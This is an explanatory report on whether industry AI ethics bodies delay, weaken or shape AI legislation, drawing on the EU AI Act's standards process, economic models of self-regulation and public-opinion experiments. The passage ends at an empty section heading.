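# Industry ethics bodies and the pre-emption of AI law: how to judge the evidence

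## What industry ethics bodies are, and what it means to pre-empt a law

An industry ethics body is a group that publishes principles, codes or technical standards for the technology of the companies that take part in it. Those companies are often its founders or funders. Since 2016 technology companies have founded, funded or staffed many such bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). Critics say the companies use them to delay or weaken binding law, or to influence its content. Defenders say the bodies do work that legislatures need, because somebody has to define a "fair" or "robust" system before a law can require one.

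One recent subject of the dispute is the European Union's decision in July 2026 to postpone a central part of the AI Act, its general law on AI. That part covers high-risk AI systems, which must meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and systems in the regulated products covered by Annex I. When the plan for a delay came out, Euronews (2025) gave analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for products will now apply from 2 August 2028. In recital 40 of the amending law, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Many members of the committee that drafts those standards are company employees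 and consultants.

A critic could argue that companies gained sixteen extra months by writing the standards slowly. But lawmakers also blamed delays with guidance and national authorities, and committees run late for reasons other than strategy. A later section weighs the evidence.

### Who founds, pays, votes and publishes

Readers can learn more about a body from who founded it, who pays for it, who votes on its texts and what it publishes than from its name.

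In a company-funded partnership, firms set up the body and supply its money, universities and campaign groups may join as partners, and a board makes the decisions. It produces reports and recommended practices that nobody has to follow. One example is the Partnership on AI, which was founded by Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and IBM, according to Wong's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*.

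Professional associations are made up of individuals. Engineers and computer scientists pay dues to the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) or the ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) and elect its officers. Volunteers, many of whom work for technology companies, write its codes of ethics and, at the IEEE, technical standards. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that neither association can stop anyone from working as a programmer, because the job needs no licence. Doctors, by contrast, can lose their licences. The paper also reports an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers moral dilemmas from software work and found no evidence that the ACM's code influenced their decisions. Such a code may still be useful in a parliamentary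 hearing, even if it has little effect on conduct.

Formal standards organisations are older and more bureaucratic. The two that matter most for the AI Act are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. A company pays a fee to its national body and asks for a place in the delegation. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory for *Bias baked in* (2025) that a company with branches in several countries can join the standards body in each. National members vote on the finished standard, but most of the drafting happens in working groups, where experts speak for themselves and their employers.

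JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts the AI Act's standards, publishes no list of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent, while 13 came from civil society. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) puts the total number of contributing experts at over 1,000, so the sample is small, and it leans towards people who advertise their role. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, told the group that industry does supply most participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Resources are part of the reason, as most of the experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive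 barriers to meaningful civil society participation, including the time it takes.

A ministry or the Commission picks the members of a government expert group, sets its question and pays its running costs. The members include company staff, academics and campaigners, and the government may adopt, rewrite or shelve the resulting text. The Commission's 2018 AI expert group worked this way. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (those that can serve many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots) is similar. Industry participation shaped the code to a significant extent, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

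The Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of leading AI developers, is the most closed of the industry ethics bodies. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded it in 2023, and its members fund it and make its decisions. It publishes work on safety practices for the most capable models.

A body can be legally independent of the company that funds it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, is one example, though it is not quite an industry ethics body because only one company backs it. Wong notes that Meta's funding alone has raised doubts about the board's independence and long-term survival.

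### Pre-emption, and what it does to a law

Pre-emption here means voluntary action by companies that makes a binding law less likely, later or weaker than it would otherwise have been. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe the law that would otherwise have existed. The definition leaves out motive, since a sincere code can pre-empt a law and a company that adopts a code to prevent one can fail. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the legal scholar Kate Klonick on social media companies that moderated content partly to forestall government regulation. This is evidence of what the companies wanted, but it does not show that any legislature held back as a result.

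Suppose a parliament is working on a bill that would require makers of CV-screening software to test it for bias every year and publish the results, starting next January. An industry committee has promised a test method but has not finished it, and parliament postpones the start date by two years. This is delay, because the law applies later but demands as much as before. If parliament instead keeps the date but removes the duty to publish because the industry's code already has members share results with customers, the law demands less, which is weakening. If parliament keeps the date and every duty but copies its definition of bias word for word from the code, that is shaping, because the law's content follows the industry body's text. Shaping does not necessarily make a law less demanding, and a strict definition in the code may even make it tougher.

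Influencing a law does not by itself pre-empt it, but it still worries people. Wong grants that voluntary rules are quicker to write and easier to change than statutes, but warns that a government that turns them into law may entrench choices that put corporate goals ahead of the public's. Defenders can point to bioethics, where ethical debate slowly shaped legislation, as Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann recount. Knowingly creating a human clone, for example, is now illegal in most places.

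### Three neighbours of pre-emption

Federal pre-emption is the legal rule by which US national law overrides state law. It differs from the pre-emption this report examines, which involves voluntary action by companies. If Congress passed a national rule on AI hiring tools and a stricter state rule lapsed as a result, that would be federal pre-emption even if no company had acted voluntarily.

Ethics washing means presenting ethical commitments mainly to look responsible or to avoid regulation, whereas pre-emption refers to the effect on a law. An early and sharp version of the complaint is Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), which credits the phrase to Chris Marsden. Wagner argued that governments unable or unwilling to regulate turn to ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option, and that ethics then becomes a new name for industry self-regulation. He described a conference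 panel where a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this. This was ethics washing without pre-emption, because the data protection law already existed and the talk of ethics did not change it.

Wagner aimed at governments too. In 2018 the Commission planned to develop AI ethics guidelines on the basis of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asked why it did not simply call for the implementation of those rights. People can go to court over a right. Restate it as an ethical guideline and they have no legal recourse when a company ignores it. He proposed six minimum criteria for an ethics framework that deserves to be taken seriously:

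- early and regular participation by all relevant outsiders
- independent external oversight
- transparent decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of what happens when a commitment and the law conflict

Wagner called the chapter a provocation, which is a fair description, because he shows how talk of ethics can substitute for law but doesn't test whether it prevented any particular law. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argued that condemnation of ethics washing had gone too far and was trivialising ethics and moral philosophy as such.

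Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It requires a rule or a regulator, so it can begin where pre-emption has failed. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, quotes the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". For example, a licensing office might require safety tests so expensive that only the three largest AI developers can afford them. The law would be strict and passed on time, but it would keep out their rivals. Dickinson takes the risk of capture as one reason to pass fewer laws about particular technologies and to rely on the general law of contract, fraud and harm. A reader may therefore accept that companies pre-empted a law and still think its absence is no loss.

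Pre-emption can also occur without any of these related practices. Suppose the makers of voice-cloning software agree to put an audible mark on everything it produces, and keep their word. A parliament then drops its labelling bill as unnecessary. Nobody has been deceived, no regulator has put the industry's interests ahead of the public's, and the public may be well off.

### How an EU law and its standards come about

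An EU law normally begins with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can each demand changes, and both must accept the same text. They usually settle their differences in negotiations that the Commission attends, reach a provisional agreement and then vote on it formally. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules, went through this process in eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026 and, after the negotiators had agreed, replaced them on 16 June with a position identical to the final act (European Parliament, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons said the agreed delay was meant to give policymakers more time to prepare standards, tools and guidelines. The Council followed on 29 June, and the European Union's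 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules had been due to apply. A law's duties can start to apply years after it enters into force. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with its obligations due in stages, so legislators could still delay some of them after passing it.

The AI Act states what a high-risk system must achieve, in matters such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are technical standards that a recognised European standards body writes at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then lists in the Official Journal. The Commission described this process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. It sent two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, a request in 2023 and an amended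 one in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials are registered with the committee as non-voting observers and advisers, and they take no part in the drafting. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, lists it. A company that follows a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may choose another route, but they must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption, so most will follow the listed standard because it is easiest.

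Until the Commission lists a standard, companies face the requirements without the presumption of conformity they had counted on, and delays to the standard become an argument for delaying the law. If standardisation fails, the Commission can issue "common specifications" of its own. Yeung and Shaw, whose work features in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, argue that it should do this for any digital product that attracts significant political disagreement, because well-resourced companies can influence the content of ordinary standards.

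### What a count of ethics documents can and cannot show

Critics often start with the number of guidelines. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, collected 200 AI guidelines, policies and codes from 37 countries and sorted them by issuer, date and the kind of rule they proposed. Of these, 129 (64.5 per cent) appeared between 2017 and 2019, 61 of them in 2018 alone. Private companies and governments each issued 24 per cent. Only nine documents (4.5 per cent) proposed legally binding rules. Companies and charities cannot make law, but even among the 48 government documents the share was only 18.7 per cent, which also works out at nine.

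The count doesn't show that soft ethics crowded out hard law. The reviewers drew mainly on two existing inventories of AI ethics guidelines and principles and added web searches for phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Principles", so they were bound to find mostly non-binding texts rather than draft statutes, which would be in a parliament's register. The timing fits just as well with principles having prepared the ground for legislation, since the same review cites a tally in which AI-related bills rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. The guidelines and the bills may also have had a common cause. The reviewers mention the Cambridge Analytica affair and the first death caused by a self-driving Uber, both in 2018, as possible reasons for the burst of guidelines, and scandals of that kind also make legislators want laws.

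A claim of pre-emption has to pass five tests, and each asks for something a tally of documents leaves out:

- **Prospect:** was a law likely in the first place?
- **Control:** did the affected companies run the body?
- **Use:** did anyone cite its work as a reason for less law?
- **Change:** did the law then move that way?
- **Alternatives:** would it have moved anyway?

The surveys don't even record control, which looks like the easiest feature to read off a list. The table of documents in the earlier survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), *Artificial Intelligence*, gives each issuer a type, such as "company" or "private sector alliance", but has no column for who paid or who voted.

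## Why companies regulate themselves before a law arrives: the theory and the experiments

Herbert Phillips, technical director of the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers, an American trade body, once wrote that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". In 1995 six Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their own controls on derivatives sales, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they hoped to head off legal restrictions. Neither example shows when the tactic works or who gains if it does.

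In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) addressed both questions with an economic model of voluntary pollution control, though they expected the basic story to hold more widely. They give the proofs in a 1998 working paper, where they also quote Phillips and the *Journal*.

### What it costs to campaign for a law

In the model, companies move first and choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the strictness of the law depends on how much each side spends. The companies then make and sell their goods under whatever rules apply. Total pollution control is

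Z = Z_V + Z_M(M, L)

where Z_V is the voluntary part, Z_M is what the law adds, M is the consumers' spending on lobbying and L is the companies'. More M makes the law stricter and more L makes it laxer, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

Before consumers can lobby, they must also find out what the pollution does to them and which remedies would work, and then agree on a strategy. The model treats this work as a fixed cost of organising. Companies have similar tasks, but the model sets their organising cost at zero because there are few of them and each knows roughly what a rule would cost it.

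Consumers have to pay for a campaign to get a law, but a voluntary cut by companies costs them nothing. They will not campaign if the voluntary cut leaves them as well off as a campaign would after they had paid for it. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by offering a smaller cut than the law would have required.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose each point of protection is worth 1 to consumers and costs companies 1. If companies have done nothing, a campaign would cost consumers 28 and produce a law of 60 points, for a net gain of 32. Companies must offer more than 32 points to prevent the campaign, because in the model consumers who campaign from a voluntary floor end up with more total protection than those who start from nothing. If each voluntary point adds a fifth of a point to the final total, the companies must offer 40. A campaign would then raise the total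 to 68, but after spending 28 the consumers would be back at 40, so they have no reason to campaign. The companies bear 40 points instead of 60 and also save their own lobbying costs, say 5.

The table varies only the cost of the campaign.

| Cost of a campaign to consumers | Smallest offer that prevents it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | Companies do nothing, and there is no law |
| 44 | 20 | Companies offer 20, and there is no law |
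| 28 | 40 | Companies offer 40, and there is no law |
| 12 | 60 | Companies offer 60, and there is no law |
| 4 | 70 | Companies refuse, since a law and the lobbying would cost them only 65. Consumers campaign and get a law of 60, worth 56 after costs |

Companies adopt voluntary rules only when campaigning is moderately expensive for consumers. When it is very expensive, companies have nothing to fear and offer nothing. When it is very cheap, consumers are too hard to satisfy and companies prefer to fight. Within the middle range, cheaper campaigning leads to stricter voluntary rules.

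In the last two rows, consumers end up with 60 points when campaigning costs 12 but only 56 when it costs 4, and the companies also do worse at the lower cost. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that governments should not automatically subsidise consumer groups to take part in rule-making, because the subsidy may destroy a voluntary arrangement that suited both sides.

They also checked the model against American data on 17 toxic chemicals whose release no law restricted at the time. From 1987 a federal law made manufacturers report what they released, which made it much easier for campaigners to learn who was polluting. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. The economists measured the threat of regulation by membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a share of each state's population. After allowing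 for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership, they found that states with a higher share of members had lower releases per dollar of manufacturing output.

So companies seem to do more when a law looks more likely. The data provide less evidence on whether voluntary action then stops the law, as critics of industry ethics bodies claim, because the study did not count bills that failed. Conservation groups can also hurt a company without help from a legislature. The share prices of reporting companies fell on the day the first figures came out, which gave managers a reason to clean up even if they expected no new rules.

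### When everybody gains

Maxwell and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, pre-emption leaves both companies and consumers better off than if the companies had done nothing and the consumers had fought for a law. Companies must gain, or they would not make the offer. Consumers are always better off campaigning from a voluntary floor than from nothing, because the total is higher and they spend less on lobbying. They give up that better campaign only if the offer is worth at least as much to them, so the offer must also be worth more than the original campaign, as 40 is more than 32 in the example.

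This result depends on the floor helping the consumers. In the proof, it does if neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Suppose the voluntary rules weakened the campaign, so that each point offered took 0.6 of a point off the final total. Companies would then need to offer only 20 points. A campaign would produce 48, leaving consumers with 20 after subtracting its cost of 28. They would accept the offer and end up worse off, because they could have had 32 if the companies had volunteered nothing.

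A chimney filter affects the politics only by reducing smoke. An ethics code could well reduce harm too, but it also gives a company's lobbyists something to cite to legislators. Critics of AI ethics bodies worry that legislators will read such a code and decide that a law is unnecessary. The model leaves this out, because it assumes that a law's strictness depends only on what the two sides spend.

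The model also assumes that companies cannot go back on their voluntary cuts. Maxwell and colleagues were thinking of firms that build the cut into their machinery, or that sell an environmental group the right to dictate how they log a forest. A published principle is much easier to drop once the bill has failed. If companies kept half of a 40-point promise, consumers would get 20. This is a concern with AI, since the companies scored in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* averaged only 52 per cent.

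Another objection is that pre-emption beats the law that lobbying would have produced, but Maxwell and colleagues show that this law is already weaker than the socially best one. Each of the many consumers has only a small stake and is tempted to let the others pay for the campaign. Suppose the best law in the example were worth 90 points. The campaign would have brought 60, and the voluntary deal brings 40. Consumers are better off with the deal only because they keep the 28 they would have spent on campaigning, so somebody who cares mainly about the level of protection could reasonably call the result a loss.

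### A regulator who can wait

Consumers in this model decide once whether to campaign, but real legislators and companies can wait and see. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a dynamic model of public regulation, self-regulation and activist boycotts as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give way.

A public rule costs money to write and enforce, so a regulator would rather the company fixed the problem itself. The company would rather not be forced to act. As long as the company might still act voluntarily, the regulator has a reason to wait. Egorov and Harstad found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. On this account, a company can delay a law before it publishes a code of conduct, because it might still publish one.

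Who benefits from self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is active. Without one, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists and hurts companies. With one, companies restrain themselves to pre-empt public rules, which helps companies and hurts activists. Maxwell and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about self-regulation, but their model leaves out the harm caused by delayed remedies.

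If Egorov and Harstad are right, campaigners in Europe have more to fear from industry ethics bodies than campaigners in the United States do, because the European Commission regularly proposes laws. They note that their predictions fit a familiar pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. This is weak evidence for their theory, since the two political systems differ in many other ways that could explain the pattern.

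### Why one company cannot do it alone

In practice each company decides for itself whether to pay for restraint, although this section has so far treated the industry as a single actor. A second example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A law would cost each company 100 and has a 50 per cent chance of passing, so each company expects to lose 50. Voluntary rules would cost each company 10 and cut the chance to 20 per cent. Each company's expected cost is then 10 plus 20, or 30, a saving of 20.

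Voluntary rules pay off when they cost less than the cost of the law multiplied by the fall in its probability. In this example, that limit is 30. If the law had started with only a 5 per cent chance, removing that chance entirely would have been worth just 5, and a company that cared only about the law would not have spent 10 on voluntary rules. Companies also join voluntary programmes when there is no serious threat of regulation, as many did with American climate schemes in the 1990s, but they must then have other reasons. The five tests therefore start with the prospect of a law.

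Now suppose the chance of a law falls only when nearly all companies join. A company that adopts the rules alone pays 10 and still expects to lose 50, for a total of 60. It would expect to lose only 50 by doing nothing, so no company wants to go first.

Once the others have signed, a company may instead be tempted to stay out. If nine companies out of ten are enough to cut the chance of a law, the tenth can pay nothing and face an expected cost of 20, while the members each face 30. If all ten are needed, a company that leaves raises its own expected cost back to 50, so it stays. Similarly, in Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies that can't coordinate may still pre-empt a law, because each will contribute when its contribution decides the outcome. But they can do so in fewer cases than companies that coordinate, and the maximum they are willing to contribute is smaller.

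A joint body gives each company some assurance that its competitors will regulate themselves too. It produces one text for all of them and a public list of signatories, so a company that stays out is easy to spot. Maxwell and colleagues therefore argued that competition authorities should let companies coordinate on pollution limits as long as the conditions for mutual gain hold. But coordination also helps companies agree on the smallest commitment that will prevent a law, and it can be hard to tell whether competitors are meeting to limit their commitments or to strengthen them.

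### What people do when companies act first

The theory holds only if people ask for less law once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), using experiments with three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, the American bird conservation organisation, helped them study the activists.

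Malhotra (2019) describes the procedure in a plain-language account. Participants first said how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about how companies could regulate themselves, and rated their support for the rule again. The voluntary programmes varied in depth and breadth. In a deep programme, companies might promise to use 70 per cent recycled content in their plastic containers, and in a shallow one 30 per cent. A broad programme covered every company in the industry, and a narrow one only half.

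Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on the stricter rule. Malhotra and his co-authors then ran simulations to see what such shifts might mean for a political contest. With no self-regulation, the side in favour of regulation dominated in 68 per cent of cases. With broad and deep programmes that fell to 4 per cent, and with broad but shallow ones to 16 per cent. The shallow version therefore brought companies about four-fifths of the political benefit of the deep one. Programmes without breadth reduced the figure only slightly. (Malhotra's sentence on this has "deep and shallow", evidently a slip for "deep but narrow".)

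In the 2017 working paper by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, support for strict rules fell "only when nearly all companies" took part. The published abstract reports only that the effects were strongest when all companies joined, so partial membership may have some effect, whereas the cost example above assumed it has none. Under that wording, half the industry might cut the chance of a law only from 50 to 45 per cent. Each member would then save 5 and pay 10, so a partial body would still be a bad investment. But half the industry might also cut the chance to 35 per cent, which would make a partial body worth having.

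Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. Participants rated the same rule twice, with a description of company efforts in between, so they could guess what the researchers were interested in, and some may have adjusted their answers to suit. They also heard only about the voluntary programme, whereas in a real dispute a campaign group would point out that 30 per cent recycled content is not much.

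Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, started from two rival hypotheses about what happens when a company adopts a contested practice such as cage-free eggs. People may decide that the private sector is handling the problem and that no law is needed, or the announcement may alert them to the problem and make them want a law. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes the project, adds the example of an energy company that publicly acknowledges climate change. That might make its customers and shareholders more willing to accept the science, and therefore a climate law.

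In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that announced changes in company practice can increase public support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political orientation. They suggested that legislators use corporate endorsements in public information campaigns. Their finding appears to contradict that of Malhotra, Monin and Tomz.

The two teams asked about different laws, however. Malhotra and his co-authors paired a modest voluntary programme with a much stricter rule, such as 30 per cent recycled plastic with an outright ban. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same practice the company had adopted. Both results could be true, because a voluntary code may reduce support for a law that goes well beyond it and raise support for one that makes the code compulsory for everyone. In this report's terms, the code would weaken the first law and shape the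 second.

Some companies may even prefer that their voluntary standards become law. Dana and Nadler cite work by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò on firms that exceed legal requirements to trigger tougher rules that raise their rivals' costs. A company that has already paid for cage-free barns loses little from a law against cages, but its competitors may lose a lot. Werner and Bartley, whom Dana and Nadler also cite, worry that voluntary schemes will instead crowd out public rules. A study that looks only for falling support for "regulation" would miss cases where voluntary action leads to tougher rules.

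### Has anyone run the experiment on AI?

Nobody seems to have repeated the Malhotra design for AI by telling people about an industry code and measuring whether they then want less law. The closest study is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Participants judged policy packages whose features the researchers varied at random to measure how much each feature mattered to them. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority, safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference either way.

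But a public that starts out preferring government rules may still ask for weaker ones after the whole industry signs a code, as Malhotra's participants did.

A poll by an American think tank gives a hint that something similar could happen. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 57 per cent of voters supported a ban on local data centres when the alternative was building them under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was safety standards, support for the identically worded ban was 38 per cent, so the middle option drew away 19 points. But the poll did not offer voluntary standards as the middle option, and its other results suggest that they would have drawn away fewer people. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24.

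In the online version of *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute explains that the mandatory standards in its poll covered extreme risks, such as AI that helps to make bioweapons or evades human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility with users. Voters chose the standards by 78 per cent to 8. Few people would defend no regulation when it is described that way, so the margin is better evidence of concern about bioweapons than of the best way to write a rule for hiring software.

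Distrust may weaken any effect of an AI code. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026, in which only 9.1 per cent thought that AI companies' own proposals for AI rules were mainly meant to protect the public. Participants in the packaging experiments, by contrast, read a description of what companies would do and had little reason to doubt it. People who assume that an AI company's promise is self-serving may not count it as a substitute for law.

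Studies disagree about how much trust affects support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either technology firms or government. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used American survey data from 2023, found that people who trusted the government were more supportive of both softer and stronger AI rules. People with high trust in AI itself were less supportive of government intervention. An industry ethics body that made people trust AI more might therefore lower the demand for law, even if nobody compared its code with a bill. But these are correlations, and people who dislike regulation may be more inclined to trust AI.

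### From packaging to AI

The result about breadth probably carries over to AI, and it may be stronger there. Anyone can understand the claim that every company in an industry has signed a code. It is harder to judge what the companies promised, especially if they promised a "fair" system rather than a container with 30 per cent recycled content. Malhotra concluded from the packaging results that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective, and that outside bodies should therefore audit what companies do and tell the public. An AI code with many signatories and vague contents would be a good candidate for such an audit.

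Full membership is easier to reach in some parts of AI than in others. Few companies build the most capable general-purpose models, so a small forum can claim to represent most of them. But the AI Act's high-risk rules also cover systems that banks, schools and employers use, and no single club has most of those organisations as members. Borders also make full membership harder to reach. A packaging agreement can cover most of the packaged goods sold in one country, but a model developer abroad can stay out of a code and still reach that country's users online.

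The model of Maxwell and colleagues fits AI less well on who campaigns, because its consumers both buy the product and suffer the pollution. A job applicant rejected by screening software did not buy it, and may never learn that it was used. Organising is very hard for such people, and in that case the model predicts that companies will not regulate themselves. Yet companies have helped to produce many AI principles. One explanation is that the threat of law comes from officials and established campaign groups, who are already organised. Another is that principles take so little money or effort that companies will publish them at the slightest threat, or for the sake of their reputation.

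In the EU, the Commission can propose a law without citizens organising first. The cost of organising arises later, when companies and civil society lobby over the text or send experts to drafting committees. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews on standards showed that civil society groups struggle to pay for this. A code that gives officials ready-made wording may therefore be more useful to companies facing an EU law than one that stops the public from campaigning.

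Survey answers also differ from votes on a bill. A participant rates one rule in private with nothing at stake, while a legislator votes on a whole text, often after a committee has rewritten it, and has a party, a government and donors to consider. Dana and Nadler report that many American activists began pressing companies directly because they had come to see legislation through Congress as too slow and too easy to block. Where that is true, majorities of 65 to 22 do not produce a law, so a code that cuts the majority by ten points has not prevented one. Public support matters most when a bill is close to passing and a few undecided members can determine the result. The experiments on officials come closest to that situation, but those officials were answering a questionnaire and had no bill to vote on.

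## How to test a claim that a body pre-empted a law

Malhotra could ask the same people about a rule before and after they read about a voluntary programme. But a parliament decides on a bill once, often after the industry has published its code, so anyone testing whether the code made a difference has to rely on the records of that one case.

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter (2013) called the evidentiary standards of research on regulatory capture "rather low". Several generations of researchers had found that laws and agency decisions matched what the regulated industry wanted, but few had shown that capture was the reason.

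In the CV-screening example, the bill includes duties to test for bias and publish the results. An industry body issues a code, and the final law omits the duty to publish. A campaign group claims that the code caused the omission.

### Prospect: was a law likely?

A code can pre-empt a law only if the law had some prospect of passing. Good evidence of that prospect is a formal proposal with a date, a sponsor who can bring it to a vote and some sign of a majority. Researchers can find this evidence in registers of bills, government work programmes, consultation papers and committee minutes.

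The number of bills is a poor guide to whether a law was likely, because bills are easy to introduce. Dickinson cites a tracker that listed over 150 federal AI bills in a single US Congress, and most bills in any Congress fail to become law.

Registers also leave out laws that officials gave up on early. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Andreas Dür, 2008) warns that researchers who pick their cases from the European Commission's database of proposals will underestimate lobbyists' influence, because lobbyists may have blocked other initiatives before the Commission decided on them. Officials may even hold back before anyone lobbies them. Dür gives the example of farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how the farm lobby will react to any reform. If an industry body succeeds completely, there could therefore be no bill at all, and a researcher who finds none should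 look for shelved consultations and internal options papers before concluding that no law was in prospect.

### Control: did the affected companies run the body?

It matters who had power over the text. The body's founding documents and statutes set out who appoints the board and who can block a publication. Its accounts or tax filings show who funds it, and its member lists show who could have taken part.

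A body's formal rules can hide unequal power among its members. Two people at European think tanks, interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), thought that larger corporations may have more control over trade associations' decisions. Funding can also make a company's control look greater than it is, since a company may pay for a body whose staff then publish things the company dislikes.

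A researcher can show that a body pre-empted a law without proving that its founders meant it to. Regulatory capture is different. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition, from a book that Carpenter edited with David Moss, that requires "the intent and action of the industry itself". A founder's memo about stopping the bill is still useful evidence of pre-emption, because it can show a researcher which clause to follow.

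### Use: did anyone cite its work as a reason for less law?

An official who deletes a proposed duty and gives the code as the reason has accepted the industry's argument. That is much better evidence than a lobbyist telling a committee that "the code already covers this", which shows only what the companies hoped for. Lobbyists' arguments appear in position papers and consultation responses. Officials' reasons appear in explanatory notes, debates and recitals (the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law), and sometimes in meeting notes that journalists obtain through leaks or freedom-of-information requests. Even responses to an official call for comments can be hard to get. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of comments sent to US agencies about AI, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) had to file a request for 146 that were not public.

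Officials also cite things that did not influence them. Tran and colleagues report that a scholar named Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that they wanted a record they could defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A minister who praises an industry code may be doing something similar, so the praise is evidence of influence only if it can be tied to a particular change.

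To count as evidence of pre-emption, an official's citation of a code must also be an argument for less law. An official might instead cite the code to argue that a legal duty would cost companies little, since they already do what the duty would require.

### Change: did the law then move that way?

Testing the claim means comparing successive drafts of the law and noting which clause changed, when, and whether the change delayed, weakened or shaped the law. Shaping alone is not pre-emption. Dates can settle a case quickly. If the duty to publish disappeared from the drafts in March and the code came out in May, the code was not the reason, unless lawmakers had seen a draft of it.

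Political scientists sometimes put the positions on a scale. Dür describes how Schneider and Baltz did this for 15 Commission proposals, using the position of the lead ministry in each country:

influence = |P − D₀| − |P − D₁|

The score is the distance between P and D₀ minus the distance between P and D₁, where P is what the group wants, D₀ is the ministry's initial position and D₁ is the final national position. The same calculation works for drafts of a bill. In an invented example, 0 means no duties and 100 is the strictest bill anyone proposed. The companies want 20, the bill starts at 80 and the law ends at 60. The gap between what the companies want and the text shrinks from 60 to 40, so they score 20.

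But with no law at all, the rules would have stayed at 0, only 20 points from what the companies wanted. By that measure, the law left them 20 points further from their goal. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of lobbying success differ depending on whether researchers consider this fallback, which they call the reversion point. The early draft is the better baseline for testing a claim that a law was weakened, provided the draft had a real chance of passing. If its sponsor proposed 80 as an opening bid and always expected 60, the companies won nothing.

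A body may also have influenced a clause that did not change. Dür points out that a group may fail to move a law its way and still prevent something worse by cancelling out its opponents' lobbying.

### Alternatives: would it have moved anyway?

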